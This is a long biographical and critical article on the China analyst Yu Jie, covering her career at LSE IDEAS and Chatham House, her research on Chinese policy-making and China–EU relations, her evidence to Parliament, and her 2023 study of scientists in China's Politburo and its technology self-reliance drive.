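# Yu Jie: career and writing on China, from LSE IDEAS to Chatham House

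## Education, consultancy and a doctorate on China and Europe

Yu Jie is senior research fellow on China in the Asia-Pacific Programme at Chatham House in London. She studies how interests inside China shape the country's foreign and economic policy. Readers who follow AI policy may know her from a 2023 study of the scientists in China's leadership and from her writing on the place of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national economic and social plan for 2026 to 2030. She took up AI late in her career, and it is one part of her work on China.

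She is not the dissident writer Yu Jie (余杰), whose name is spelled the same in Latin letters. She signed her early work Jie Yu or Cherry Yu, and both forms appear in *Yu, Jie*, the list of her publications at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE).

Yu has spent most of her career at LSE IDEAS and Chatham House. She started at LSE IDEAS, LSE's foreign policy think tank, in 2011 as a doctoral student and later headed its China research project, China Foresight. Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a policy institute that takes no institutional positions, so its publications present their authors' own views.

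### Party, ministries and companies

Yu assumes readers have some knowledge of how the Chinese state works. The Chinese Communist Party stands above the government. The Politburo, which has 24 members, leads the Party, and seven of those members form its Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries, and the Party controls them by choosing senior officials and distributing resources.

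State-owned companies fit awkwardly into this order. Yu and Ridout (2021), in *Who decides China's foreign policy?*, describe them as a cross between a corporation and a ministry. The Party picks the heads of the most powerful ones and gives them the rank of a minister or a provincial governor. Among Chinese officials, power depends more on rank than on professional experience. Some of these companies have the same rank as the central bodies that regulate them, and often more money and political weight. They regularly bypass the ministries and talk directly to members of the Standing Committee.

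### From Warwick to Roland Berger

In LSE's *Jie (Cherry) Yu*, an interview from her time at China Foresight, Yu traces her interest in Chinese foreign policy to her move to Britain at 16 to take her A-levels. She found that the China she knew from home was very different from the one other people saw. She took a degree in politics and international studies at Warwick in 2007 and a master's in international relations at LSE in 2008. During her master's year she was also deputy editor of *Millennium*, an LSE journal of international studies.

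She then worked as a management consultant in the London office of Roland Berger, a European consultancy, from 2009 to 2011, according to Chatham House's *Yu Jie*. She advised Chinese state-owned companies that wanted to invest in Europe and European conglomerates that wanted to enter the Chinese market or do better there. Her projects covered aviation, energy, chemicals and nuclear power, and LSE's *Dr Yu Jie* names three of the companies: the European aerospace group EADS, the car maker Shanghai Automotive (SAIC) and China General Nuclear Group. She began her doctorate in 2010, so the two overlapped for about a year.

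Yu wrote about companies like these in *Firms with Chinese Characteristics*, a 2012 essay in LSE IDEAS's *China's Geoeconomic Strategy*. She said Western media and governments were portraying Chinese companies as soldiers in an economic Trojan horse, quietly buying up the world. She thought this grossly overestimated them. The Chinese government was urging companies to "Go Global", in a campaign she dates to 2006, but their closeness to the government also held them back.

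She sorts the companies into three kinds: China's sovereign wealth fund; the large state-owned enterprises, 125 of which then answered to a supervisory commission called SASAC; and big private firms such as Huawei, Lenovo and Geely. All of them needed the Ministry of Commerce to approve every plan to invest abroad, at the central level for the largest deals and at the provincial level for the rest. SASAC, the central bank, the banking regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, also had their own interests in these plans. Any of these bodies could veto a project that it thought unviable or a threat to its own department.

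According to Yu, the government also sometimes pushed companies into deals that would plainly lose money, to improve relations with the country concerned, and then left the companies to bear the loss. She writes of "considerable evidence" for this but names no deal, so the claim rests largely on her word. She is more specific about the consequences of failure, writing that when the oil company CNOOC lost its bid for the American firm Unocal, its chief executive cut his own salary and sent a letter of self-criticism to SASAC and the Party's personnel department.

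In Yu's view, the companies' lack of managers who could run a business abroad was a bigger obstacle than politics. They hired leading consultancies and investment banks to plan their expansion. Yu, who had recently worked for such a consultancy, wrote that some companies believed paying for advice was the same as having the skill. She added that the advisers often designed strategies for clients with settled and transparent corporate governance, which these companies did not have.

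One of her cases involves SAIC, a company she knew from Roland Berger. After SAIC's managers began cutting hundreds of jobs at the car maker Ssangyong, the workers went on strike for nearly two months, barricaded themselves in the factory and locked the managers out. SAIC had to withdraw its management. Another state-owned car maker, which she doesn't name, entered Europe without arranging loans for its customers, because Chinese buyers mostly paid for a car in full upfront. It sold about a tenth of what it had planned. These cases reflect her consulting background, and explain why investments fail better than how Beijing makes policy.

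### The thesis

Yu's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Partnership or partnerships?*, examined policy-making in relations between China and the European Union from 2001 to 2013. Earlier scholarship had mostly treated these relations as ties between Beijing and Brussels, or between Beijing and the capitals of the member states. Yu looked inside the governments and asked how far the interests of many different foreign policy actors determined the relationship. The plural in her title also suggests that there might be several partnerships where the diplomats spoke of one.

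On the Chinese side, Yu separates the Party, which has the last word, from the government institutions beneath it and from companies in renewable energy and climate-related business. She then examines how much the shift in China's foreign policy priorities and the growing number of players in policymaking each altered China's policy towards the EU over the period. For every round of bargaining, she asks who shaped it, which policy each participant was bargaining over, and what resulted.

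The thesis also covers whether the Europeans noticed that China's agenda had changed, and whether they responded well when power moved from one institution in Beijing to another. This matters in practice because a European official who keeps cultivating a ministry after it has lost influence may reach an agreement that nobody in Beijing will carry out.

Her two cases are climate change and renewable energy. They suit the question because a target for emissions or clean power affects planners, environmental officials, electricity companies and equipment makers, who have little reason to want the same thing. Berger, Fischer and colleagues (2013) also considered public and private interests together in *China–Europe Relations in the Mitigation of Climate Change*, when the prevailing view was that China and Europe were in conflict despite heavy investment on both sides.

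Yu relied on a large number of in-depth interviews, many with members of the political and commercial elite, and used secondary sources to corroborate what she heard. Interviews are useful here because published Chinese policy documents are full of jargon and reveal little about who argued with whom. But officials and executives have an incentive to exaggerate their own part in a decision, and secondary sources can correct for that only where someone else has written about the episode.

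### The solar panel dispute

A smaller example of this approach dates from 2013, the year before she finished her doctorate. Earlier that year the European Commission, the EU's executive, had imposed temporary anti-dumping duties, which are meant to offset unfairly low prices, on Chinese solar panels. In *The dispute between China and the EU over solar panels*, Yu (2013) treats the dispute as a story about a divided Europe rather than a quarrel between two trading blocs.

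The EU's own aims were part of the problem. It had promoted sustainable development in China and offered technical assistance on renewable energy. But as Chinese manufacturers grew from junior partners keen to learn into formidable competitors, helping them began to conflict with Europe's economic interests. The trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, wanted duties but failed to persuade most of the member states with mature solar industries. Germany, the leading solar producer among them, opposed both the investigation and the tariffs. This gave China an opportunity to play member states off against one another. The Chinese government had already learned to deal with national capitals alongside Brussels, and the affair encouraged it to sideline the Commission further.

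Yu advised the EU to look for common interests with China and stop trying to build the relationship on common values. Some European leaders had assumed that economic reform would lead to political reform and draw China towards liberal democracy. She judged that the EU had misread what China wanted and taken on more than it could achieve.

The article only partly follows her method, though. It separates Europe into the Commission, the member states and their industries, but treats China almost as a single actor. Chinese manufacturers appear as competitors, and as partners confused by Europe's mixed signals, but Yu describes no disagreements between ministries in Beijing and doesn't say whether the panel makers and the Ministry of Commerce wanted the same settlement. She even faults the EU for misunderstanding China's "core interests", as if the country had a single set of them, the assumption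 her thesis set out to question.

### Who bargains in Beijing

Yu's thesis found that China's central and provincial governments often lack the industry knowledge and administrative capacity to check whether a proposed project is feasible. The company proposing the project has that knowledge, so officials depend on the information it supplies, and state-owned companies, in the words of the thesis, "become de-facto decision makers in their specialized fields". Yu returned to this finding in the 2021 paper with Lucy Ridout on investment under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Yu and Ridout give the example of power plants in Pakistan, where only the state companies that specialised in electricity and construction knew enough to contribute to the early plans.

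In her 2012 essay, Yu described the companies' relationship with the government as "somewhat submissive". In 2021 she and Ridout rejected that description. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a ministry can hold a veto and still not know enough to use it well, but the later one clearly puts more emphasis on the companies.

The finding rests on the idea, which runs through most of Yu's work, that Chinese policy comes out of bargaining among domestic actors. Yu and Ridout take their model from the political scientist Graham Allison, who explained government decisions as the result of bargaining between agencies with different interests. In climate policy, for example, the NDRC prefers to meet emission targets by handing out quotas for the use of renewable energy, while the environment ministry wants a total reduction across all manufacturing. The five largest power companies, with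 their big share of coal-fired generation, have in the past fought against carbon quotas altogether, which slowed the government's climate programme.

Industrial policy has worked in a similar way. The industry ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering first proposed Made in China 2025, the plan to make the country self-reliant in ten strategic sectors. The ministry then had to share responsibility and budget with the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

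The 2021 paper also examines the role of provincial governments in foreign policy. Drawing on the political scientist Audrye Wong, Yu and Ridout write that a province can bend a central directive while carrying it out, refuse to adopt it, or devise a policy that suits local interests and persuade Beijing to adopt it. They use Shanghai, Yunnan and Shaanxi as their cases.

Xi Jinping has pulled power back towards the Party, so how far all this still holds is open to argument. *The EU and China*, an article on climate and energy cooperation in the journal *EuropeNow*, argues that real power lies with the Party rather than with the government energy and climate offices that Brussels deals with. A good working relationship with a senior official in those offices is at risk as soon as the official loses influence in the Party. This supports Yu's warning to Europeans against looking only at their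 formal counterparts, but it also suggests that the ministries may be weaker bargainers than her account implies.

Yu and Ridout concede much of this. The Politburo can redraw a ministry's powers, and it restructured the NDRC three times in 15 years to limit its influence. The Standing Committee still decides questions of sovereignty, territory and the use of troops, and the paper leaves out the government's dealings with the military. The bargaining is mostly over matters such as trade, aid and climate. Both cases in Yu's thesis come from these areas, where her account is most likely to be right, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would handle a territorial dispute.

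## China Foresight, Chatham House and public roles

Yu joined LSE IDEAS in 2011, but it isn't clear when she became head of China Foresight. Chatham House lists her as its head from 2011 to 2018, while LSE says she became head some time after joining. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation that published an article of hers in July 2016, describes her as China Foresight's project manager in an undated profile. By 2017 she was signing her work as its head. LSE's version is probably right, and Chatham House's dates seem to cover all her years at LSE IDEAS.

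She moved to Chatham House in 2018 as a research fellow on China. She still had that title in June 2019, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2019), but a speaker biography for a 2020 event lists her as a senior research fellow. She has remained an associate of LSE IDEAS.

In an interview with LSE, Yu said her China Foresight job combined public work with research on the domestic sources of Chinese foreign policy. She explained China's leadership to officials in Whitehall and to the public, often through the BBC, and briefed the Cabinet Office on what Brexit meant for relations with China. She taught at LSE and at its summer school with Peking University in Beijing.

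### Brexit and Hinkley Point C

In 2015, when the British government was proclaiming a "golden era" in relations with China, Yu warned that leaving the EU could cut it short. LSE's list of her publications includes two more articles on the subject from 2016. One was about China's unexpectedly strong support for the Remain campaign. In the other, she urged both countries not to let a delay to Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in Somerset, spoil their relations. Theresa May had put the project on hold when she became prime minister. China General Nuclear (CGN), one of the companies Yu had worked with as a consultant, was investing in it alongside the French company EDF.

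Yu (2017) set out the argument at length in *After Brexit*. She thought the vote had deprived Chinese investors of what they had seen as a gateway to an EU market of more than 500 million consumers, and Beijing of the British support it had counted on in its campaign for "market economy status". This classification in trade law makes it harder for other countries to put anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods.

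She advised Beijing not to overreact to the Hinkley delay. She thought May's government was justified in reviewing such a complicated project, for many reasons unrelated to China. CGN had committed £6 billion, which she considered a daunting sum to finance. She wanted Beijing to weigh the costs and benefits of each infrastructure project separately, because investing in big British projects would not automatically bring good returns or political influence.

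Her advice to Europe is easier to dispute. She argued that the EU should stay out of China's internal political reform and give values less weight in its policy. She wrote that the Party sees European efforts at democratisation as a threat to its legitimacy, and that a sudden political transition like those of the Arab Spring would make China a more turbulent partner. This is a reasonable argument against trying to change China's political system, but a much weaker one against raising particular human rights cases, which a government can do without expecting the Party to lose power. Yu also wrote in the same article that Britain and China shouldn't use investment to conceal their differences over human rights and the rule of law.

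### Who runs the Belt and Road

In *The belt and road initiative*, Yu (2018) applied Graham Allison's model of bargaining between agencies to China's overseas infrastructure programme, three years before she and Ridout used it. She described the initiative as a container into which Chinese officials could throw almost anything. After the leadership formally adopted it in December 2014, all 31 provincial-level governments rushed to list the projects and industries they wanted it to support. The central government hoped to use up surplus industrial capacity, secure the country's energy supply and stabilise its western borders.

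The NDRC, the main planning agency, formally coordinated the initiative with some help from the commerce and foreign ministries, but in practice a "small leading group" of very senior officials met monthly to settle disagreements. Zhang Gaoli, a member of the Standing Committee, chaired the group with four deputies, and the NDRC couldn't overrule any of the five. Another 15 ministries and agencies influenced the choice of projects. For a high-speed railway, the finance ministry would look for a solid return and a country that could repay its loans, and the transport ministry for a company that could lay the track quickly.

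Party rank complicated matters further. The transport minister ranked 41st in the Party's Central Committee. The leader of Chongqing, a large western municipality, ranked 14th and sat on the Politburo, so in Yu's account Chongqing could override the minister. Some provincial leaders and heads of state companies went straight to members of the leading group for approval.

The article explains well who could bargain. But Yu doesn't follow any one railway or port from start to finish, so it is hard to know how often a province overruled a ministry. She also repeats her 2012 description of state companies as "somewhat submissive" to the government, shortly after describing chief executives who go over ministers' heads. She and Ridout chose between these two views only in 2021.

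Yu also thought China lacked the expertise for such a programme. She reported, from an interview with Chinese academics, that fewer than 20 specialists in the country closely followed the politics of Central Asia and the Middle East.

The article's discussion of Europe repeats whole paragraphs from *After Brexit*, so the two are not independent evidence for the same view. It adds one case, a joint fund set up by the European Investment Bank and the Silk Road Fund, a Chinese state fund that invests in Belt and Road projects. Yu interviewed staff from both institutions in Beijing in 2017 and found little sign that the joint fund was ready to start.

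### Evidence to Parliament

Yu first gave evidence to Parliament on 28 March 2017, when the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee was beginning an inquiry into relations with China. Britain formally notified the EU that it was leaving the next day. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), she told MPs that CGN valued Hinkley more for political reasons than for its economic viability, and had little experience of dealing with campaign groups and civil society. She expected Brexit to put off Chinese companies that wanted a base for selling to Europe, but to make little difference to those buying British technology.

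Yu's main complaint was that Chinese officials no longer knew whom to contact in London. She said the Treasury had led on China when George Osborne was chancellor, and they had lost their point of contact when he left. Gary Campkin of TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, replied that it was quite clear who did what. Yu gave the example of a visit in December 2016 by Yang Jiechi, probably the most senior official in Chinese foreign policy. When Yang raised the idea of a free trade agreement, she said, Foreign Office officials looked perplexed and uninterested. The chair, Crispin Blunt, said the Chinese should surely have been talking to the trade department. If so, even Yang had approached the wrong department, which tends to support Yu's complaint.

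Yu told LSE that she was 31 when she testified and that the committee had heard no younger expert witness since 1945. The committee's transcript gives no ages, so it does not confirm her claim.

On 5 June 2019 she appeared before the House of Commons International Trade Committee for its inquiry into the trade implications of the Belt and Road. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2019) shows that, as in her article, she presented the programme as a matter of domestic politics. She said the Party needed a healthy economy to keep its legitimacy, and that foreign investors were confused because every province interpreted the Belt and Road in its own way. She also gave a strategic reason for the programme. Beijing wanted alternatives to the Strait of Malacca, which carried about 75% of China's oil trade and which, she said, the United States and its allies controlled.

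MPs asked what would happen if Britain turned against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that hoped to supply British 5G networks. Yu expected very little effect on economic relations, because China's economy was slowing and Beijing needed to keep its partners. Peter Lu, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, warned that a complete ban without evidence would upset many people in China. Yu also said that after Brexit Britain would be free to negotiate its own investment treaty with China, but when the MP Gareth Thomas pressed her for practical examples, she offered only a hypothetical deal on fisheries.

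Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks in July 2020. Its relations with China had by then worsened for other reasons too. On 3 March 2021, Yu told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that confrontation had come to dominate the relationship, ahead of competition and cooperation. She blamed Beijing's national security law in Hong Kong, the treatment of Xinjiang and the pandemic. *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records the session, which she described as her third appearance before Parliament. The other witness was Charles Parton of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank.

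Both witnesses supported a new law to screen foreign investment for security risks, but they disagreed about how to apply it. Yu wanted officials to distinguish companies that invest on behalf of the Chinese state from those that are simply doing business. Parton thought ownership was irrelevant because any Chinese company would have to obey the Party, and he wanted the screening to concentrate on the technology. Yu's distinction follows from her work on companies with interests of their own. But in *After Brexit* she had written that it was difficult to tell whether a state company's investment was political or commercial. Screening officials would face the same problem, which makes Parton's test easier to use.

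They also disagreed about the Royal Navy. Yu had named freedom of navigation as a security challenge for Britain, but she couldn't see why the government was so keen to send aircraft carriers to the South China Sea when Britain and China had no fundamental geopolitical conflict. Parton thought upholding the law of the sea was reason enough. Asked about a boycott of the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, Yu said that naming and shaming China over Xinjiang would only unite the Party and the population.

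### Commentary and other roles

Yu has also written shorter pieces for a wider readership. In 2018 she published an opinion article in the *Financial Times* when Xi abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and she counts it and the 2017 evidence among the highlights of her career. In *EU-China relations require a cautious reset* (2019), she observed that Europe had little wish to join the power struggle between Washington and Beijing. In an article on the Public Finance Focus website, under *Dr Yu Jie (Cherry)*, she describes winning hearts and minds as the ultimate challenge for a Chinese foreign policy with global ambitions.

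She has written for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world. In 2022 she wrote about what China's new sustainable development initiative abroad would need to succeed. In March 2023 she questioned how long China could stay close to Russia without alienating Europe. In September 2024, before the American presidential election, she examined how Beijing was trying to keep its deteriorating relations with the United States from holding back growth. In all of these articles she presents China's foreign policy as having to serve its economy, as she also told MPs in 2019.

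LSE named her one of its "Leading Women" in 2018 for her teaching and public engagement. She is a Young Leader at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting in Singapore on Asian security. She also leads a project under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to advance China studies and policy research. The European Commission and UK Research and Innovation fund the project. She has briefed the Cabinet Office, the EU's diplomatic service and, according to Chatham House, senior policymakers from G20 governments.

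### Clients and independence

Chatham House says in its profile of Yu that she advises large London-listed companies in the FTSE 100 and major financial institutions on China's economy and geopolitics. It doesn't name them or say whether they pay her.

The European Leadership Network, which published her 2019 commentary, lists the Silk Road Fund among the bodies she regularly briefs. LSE's page on her as an associate still does too, but Chatham House's current profile doesn't mention these briefings. The 2020 speaker biography says that she "advises" the fund, which suggests a closer relationship but may just be a different choice of word. None of the biographies explains what the briefings covered or when they took place.

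Work like this raises a question about a think-tank analyst's independence, because the clients have a stake in the subject. A bank with business in China may prefer a calm account of the risks, and a Chinese state fund may prefer a sympathetic one. Yu's research also depends on interviews with officials and executives, who can stop talking to her if they dislike what she writes. Most specialists on China's government face that risk, whether or not they have clients.

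Yu discussed both CGN, a former consultancy client, and the Silk Road Fund, which she briefed, in her evidence to Parliament. Her remarks about CGN in 2017 were unflattering. In 2019 she told MPs that the fund was very interested in investing in Britain but couldn't find anyone to brief it on Brexit. She also welcomed its plan to add an environmental evaluation to every project. She introduced herself by her posts at Chatham House and LSE IDEAS, and the chair hadn't asked the witnesses about clients. Her public biographies from that period mentioned her briefings to the fund.

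Chatham House takes no institutional position, so Yu is responsible for her own conclusions. That policy doesn't address conflicts of interest, and neither does the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it.

Yu told LSE that she tries to offer a more balanced or objective view of China, "without advocating Beijing's propaganda either". Her public statements mostly fit that description. She told MPs in 2019 that China "is not a market economy", which goes against one of Beijing's main trade demands, and told peers in 2021 that Beijing was running a "very toxic, assertive diplomacy". Her doubts about aircraft carriers, an Olympic boycott and a foreign policy built on values are more convenient for Beijing, but many people without Chinese clients share them. Nothing in these records suggests that a client influenced her conclusions,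 though readers could judge this better if they knew who the clients were.

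## The 2023 study of scientists in China's leadership

Yu came to write about technology through party politics. In September 2022 she began a three-part series for *The World Today*, Chatham House's magazine, on the Communist Party's 20th National Congress, the five-yearly meeting at which the Party presents its leaders and programme. In the first part, *A guide to the Chinese Communist Party's National Congress* (2022), Yu explains how the Party fills the Politburo and does not discuss technology. Candidates need at least ministerial rank, or the equivalent in the army, and must be under 62. Delegates take part in a straw poll, but the preferences of sitting Politburo members matter more, and the final vote is ceremonial.

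A week later, *China Party Congress* (2022) treated technology as a question of security. Yu expected Xi to build his report to the congress around "common prosperity" for the economy and "self-reliance" for security. The most valuable parts of China's tech industry still depended on foreign suppliers, and Chinese leaders wanted to make critical technologies at home so that other governments couldn't cut off the supply.

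During the congress Yu wrote an article for Nikkei Asia, which Chatham House republished as *Xi Jinping prepares the Communist party for new reality* (2022). She counted some 73 mentions of security in the summary of Xi's report. But she thought that closing China off was "not a viable option", because Chinese innovation had traditionally relied on foreign contacts and talent. She also predicted that Xi would promote more technocrats and more executives of strategic state companies to the Politburo, which he did within days. In *Beijing briefing* (2023), written after China's parliament had appointed a new cabinet that March, she wrote that Xi's appointees had to deliver a technology-led recovery and would find it hard to restore growth.

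### Five scientists in the Politburo

Chatham House published Yu's research paper on the new leaders, *China's new scientists*, in July 2023. The paper drew on speeches, policy documents and other published sources. Unlike her thesis, it did not use interviews.

Eleven of the 24 Politburo members were new, and Yu counts five of them as prominent scientists. Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun had led space programmes, Li Ganjie had directed the nuclear safety agency, Chen Jining was an environmental engineer and Zhang Guoqing had run an arms manufacturer. Only one member, He Lifeng, had a strong background in macroeconomic planning, down from three. Yu reads this as a fundamental shift in Party policy, from prioritising double-digit growth to building an economy that could withstand shocks from abroad.

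The count depends on who qualifies as a scientist. South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party looks to science cadres* puts the number of new members with scientific or technical qualifications at six or more, including an expert in public health. But Yu's own profile of Zhang lists a degree in electrical engineering and no research post. He started as a project manager for the Middle East at China North Industries Group and rose to chief executive. Yu's argument would work about as well with four or six scientists as with five.

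In a September 2022 article, Yu had written that Xi no longer wanted to define progress by double-digit growth, and that the Party had signalled this in 2017. But the Politburo chosen in 2017 had three planners in it. The policy therefore seems to have changed five years before the personnel did, which makes the line-up a weaker guide to Xi's intentions than Yu suggests.

Xi's two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, trained as engineers, as did the former premier Li Peng. Yu acknowledges this but says the present group stands out for its size, its seniority and its experience of leading advanced research. She also calls all five Xi's protégés, so he may have wanted scientists, or he may have wanted loyal people and found several of them in science and industry.

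Later appointments favour the first explanation. The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top* (2026) describes a study by the analysts Li and Zhao, who found that Beijing was recruiting members of its scientific academies in fields such as AI and robotics to the Central Committee, the larger body below the Politburo. One of these academy members, the AI specialist Chen Jie, is also a vice-minister for education.

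### Outsiders, and what became of them

Chen Jining is a good example of the kind of official Yu has in mind. He studied engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate at Imperial College London and stayed there as a researcher until 1998. He returned to Tsinghua and became its president in 2012. In 2015 he moved into government as environment minister, where he pushed through several radical measures against vested interests and gained a reputation for getting things done. He became acting mayor of Beijing in 2017 and party secretary of Shanghai in 2022. Yu calls the Shanghai post a crucial stepping stone to the Standing Committee.

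Yu thinks people like Chen suit Xi because they are outsiders. An official who has spent decades rising through one province has allies there and owes them favours. A scientist from a university or space contractor has fewer such ties and more reason to side with the national leadership. This follows from Yu's earlier work on the Belt and Road, in which provinces bent central directives to serve their own interests. Putting outsiders in charge of provinces is one way for Xi to limit that.

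But the five had been in politics for some time by 2022. Yuan had held provincial posts since 2013, most of them in Zhejiang. Zhang had worked in Chongqing, Tianjin and Liaoning over the same period, and Ma had run Shenzhen, Guangdong and Xinjiang. Yu describes these as "relatively brief stints", but nine years is long enough to promote many people. Ma and Yuan also had ties through their industry, as both had learned from the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, worked for the same state space company and helped lead the same lunar mission. Yu supports her point that aerospace engineers deal little with local officials by citing an article in *The Diplomat* whose title raises the possibility of an "aerospace clique".

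Ma's downfall is the best test of the argument so far. The Party put him under investigation in April 2026 and expelled him in July. According to AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026), investigators found that he had sought benefits for others in the appointment of officials. His former chief of staff in Shenzhen, who rose through the ranks in Guangdong while Ma was governor, is also under investigation, as are some officials in Xinjiang who were promoted after Ma took over there. If the allegations are true, Ma built a local following in two places within about a decade. In November prosecutors charged him with taking bribes. According to AsiaOne's *China indicts ex-Politburo member Ma Xingrui for bribery* (2026), the charges also cover his years as head of the space company.

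All of this comes from the Party's own investigators and prosecutors. The Winnipeg Free Press article *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in Xi's anti-corruption campaign* (2026) notes that analysts see the campaign as a way to enforce loyalty to Xi as well as root out corruption.

On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced that Chen was also under investigation for suspected severe violations of discipline and law. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) gives no further details. 14ymedio's *El Partido Comunista chino purga a su jefe en Shanghái* (2026) describes him as a possible successor to Xi and the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to face such an investigation, after Ma and two generals.

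The other three have fared better. Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing* (2026), dated 7 December, announces that Zhang will take over Shanghai. He remains a vice-premier. Yuan was still party secretary of Chongqing in late November, as the headline of 华龙网's *市委六届十次全会召开 市委常委会主持 市委书记袁家军讲话* (2026) shows. Li was not among the four members under investigation.

Yu expected some of the five to become candidates for the future leadership because of their experience and Xi's trust in them. She was right about Chen's prospects, but Xi's trust proved less secure than she assumed. Zhang now holds the post she saw as a route to the Standing Committee.

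### Chokepoints and the new commission

Yu saw the five's task as helping China overcome its chokepoints, the technologies and components it has to import from a few foreign suppliers. *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, identified about 35 chokepoints in a 2018 series of articles. Most came from the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and very few Chinese companies could design and make their own versions. The most acute were advanced semiconductors, aircraft engines and specialised steel alloys.

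Yu gives two reasons why Chinese research had not closed these gaps. Universities and institutes often made discoveries but rarely turned them into products. Chinese companies also doubted the quality of domestic goods and preferred to buy high-end parts from foreign suppliers they trusted. American export controls weaken the second reason, because a company that can't buy abroad has to try a Chinese supplier. Yu describes the controls mainly as pressure on China and doesn't consider that they might create customers for its chipmakers.

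She traces the leadership's anxiety back to the 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut off China's access to critical civilian and military technology. Taiwan is a more recent worry because it made about 60% of the world's semiconductors, and a war over the island would disrupt the supply China relied on.

In March 2023 China set up a Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body with authority over the science ministry, to speed up the work. When Yu's paper came out, nobody outside knew who would lead the commission. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) reports that the chair is Ding Xuexiang, the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee. The commission appears to meet about four times a year. It approves new state laboratories and large national projects, such as one for exploring and mining deep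 underground, and reviews how the government spends its science budget. Goodrich found almost no public mention of its work on semiconductors or AI, but thinks it is almost certainly involved in both.

Ding isn't one of Yu's five. In 2023 three of the five were running a city or a region, and Li was in charge of Party personnel. Only Zhang had national science programmes in his portfolio. The five could still recruit researchers and support local companies, as Yu shows, but most of them could not direct the national effort. Their promotion therefore looks more like a reward and a signal of priorities than a way of getting the science done.

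### Infrastructure and space

Yu's central claim is that scientific progress needs both "infrastructure", meaning money and institutions, and "space", meaning academic freedom, the chance to think critically and regular exchanges with scientists abroad. She argues that China has plenty of infrastructure but is rapidly losing the space.

Her evidence on infrastructure is mostly solid. Chinese universities awarded about 1.4 million bachelor's degrees in engineering in 2020, seven times as many as American universities did. A scientist returning from abroad could expect a salary of around $150,000, and eligible start-ups could get $300,000 to $600,000. As party secretary of Shandong, Li Ganjie had officials set numerical targets for bringing scientists home, especially in AI and biochemistry, and made meeting them a condition of promotion. Yu is less careful about research spending. She writes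 that spending on basic research has grown rapidly as a share of GDP, but her chart shows spending on all research and development.

Yu uses the careers of the five to show the value of exchanges with other countries. She writes that all of them spent substantial time studying or working in advanced economies. This is true of Chen, Yuan (a research fellow in Germany) and Li (who studied in France and later worked at the embassy in Paris), but her profiles of Ma and Zhang list no such period. Chen is her best example because he came home when, by her account, politics interfered less with science. As president of Tsinghua, he warned against turning out students like "high-performing robots without individual character".

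Talent reshoring, the effort to draw Chinese scientists back from abroad, is harder to reconcile with the argument that space is shrinking so fast. Yu answers that the United States helped to drive scientists home. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic and scientific espionage that concentrated on elite universities. It led to very few arrests of scientists but frightened many others.

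Her figures for the return flow come from the OECD, which counted published scientists moving between countries. China went from a net loss of 336 in 2015 to a net gain of 3,109 in 2021, while the United States went from a net gain of 2,920 to a net loss of 896. Yu's table gives these numbers in thousands, which can't be right, because China would then have gained more than three million publishing scientists in a single year, over twice the number of engineering degrees its universities awarded in 2020. The figures are probably numbers of people, and a gain of about 3,100 is small for a country of China's size.

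The same table weakens her explanation. The EU went from a net loss of 4,102 scientists to a net gain of 2,256, a bigger turnaround than China's, which American suspicion of Chinese researchers can hardly explain. The table also covers only two years, one of them in the middle of the pandemic.

Yu also argues that the Party's return to the centre of Chinese life has changed young people's ambitions. Science and engineering graduates who might once have hoped to become the next Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, now prefer a secure government job, so research institutes and small tech companies lose recruits. She repeated the point later that year in a *Financial Times* article, *China's quest for self-reliance risks choking innovation* (2023), which said graduates were choosing the civil service over making chips or designing aircraft engines. The claim is plausible, but neither piece supports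 it with survey or recruitment figures. The economy was also weak, and in a downturn many graduates would choose a safe job whatever they thought of the Party.

Later research gives mixed support to the idea that space is shrinking. Goodrich, citing other work from his institute, IGCC, writes that scientists already spend more time on Party ideology than on research. *The Communist Party's Steering of China's Science, Technology, and Innovation System* (2024), a joint study by IGCC and the German think tank MERICS, found that changes in practice had so far been smaller than promised on paper. They probably didn't completely overhaul how China does science, though new rules and individual party secretaries significantly affected how institutions were managed.

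### Testing the forecast

Yu concluded that as debate narrowed at home and relations with the West worsened, China "will struggle to achieve Xi's ambitious targets". She did not give a date or a measure of success. A few months earlier, Ding (2023) had warned in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* that efforts to assess the self-reliance campaign would be fruitless without clear metrics, partly because it was getting harder to tell domestic companies from foreign ones.

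"Struggle" is a poor description of China's record in AI, which Yu names as one of the sectors in which Xi wanted self-reliance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled leading American reasoning models and which anyone could download and run. By December 2026 the best of these open-weight models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest American systems.

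It fits chips much better. The Takshashila Institution's *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025) found that China still depended on foreign companies for advanced chips, the equipment to make them and the software to design them. China also has much less computing capacity for AI than the United States, partly because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia. Huawei's chips are good enough for some uses, though, and DeepSeek has adapted models to run on them.

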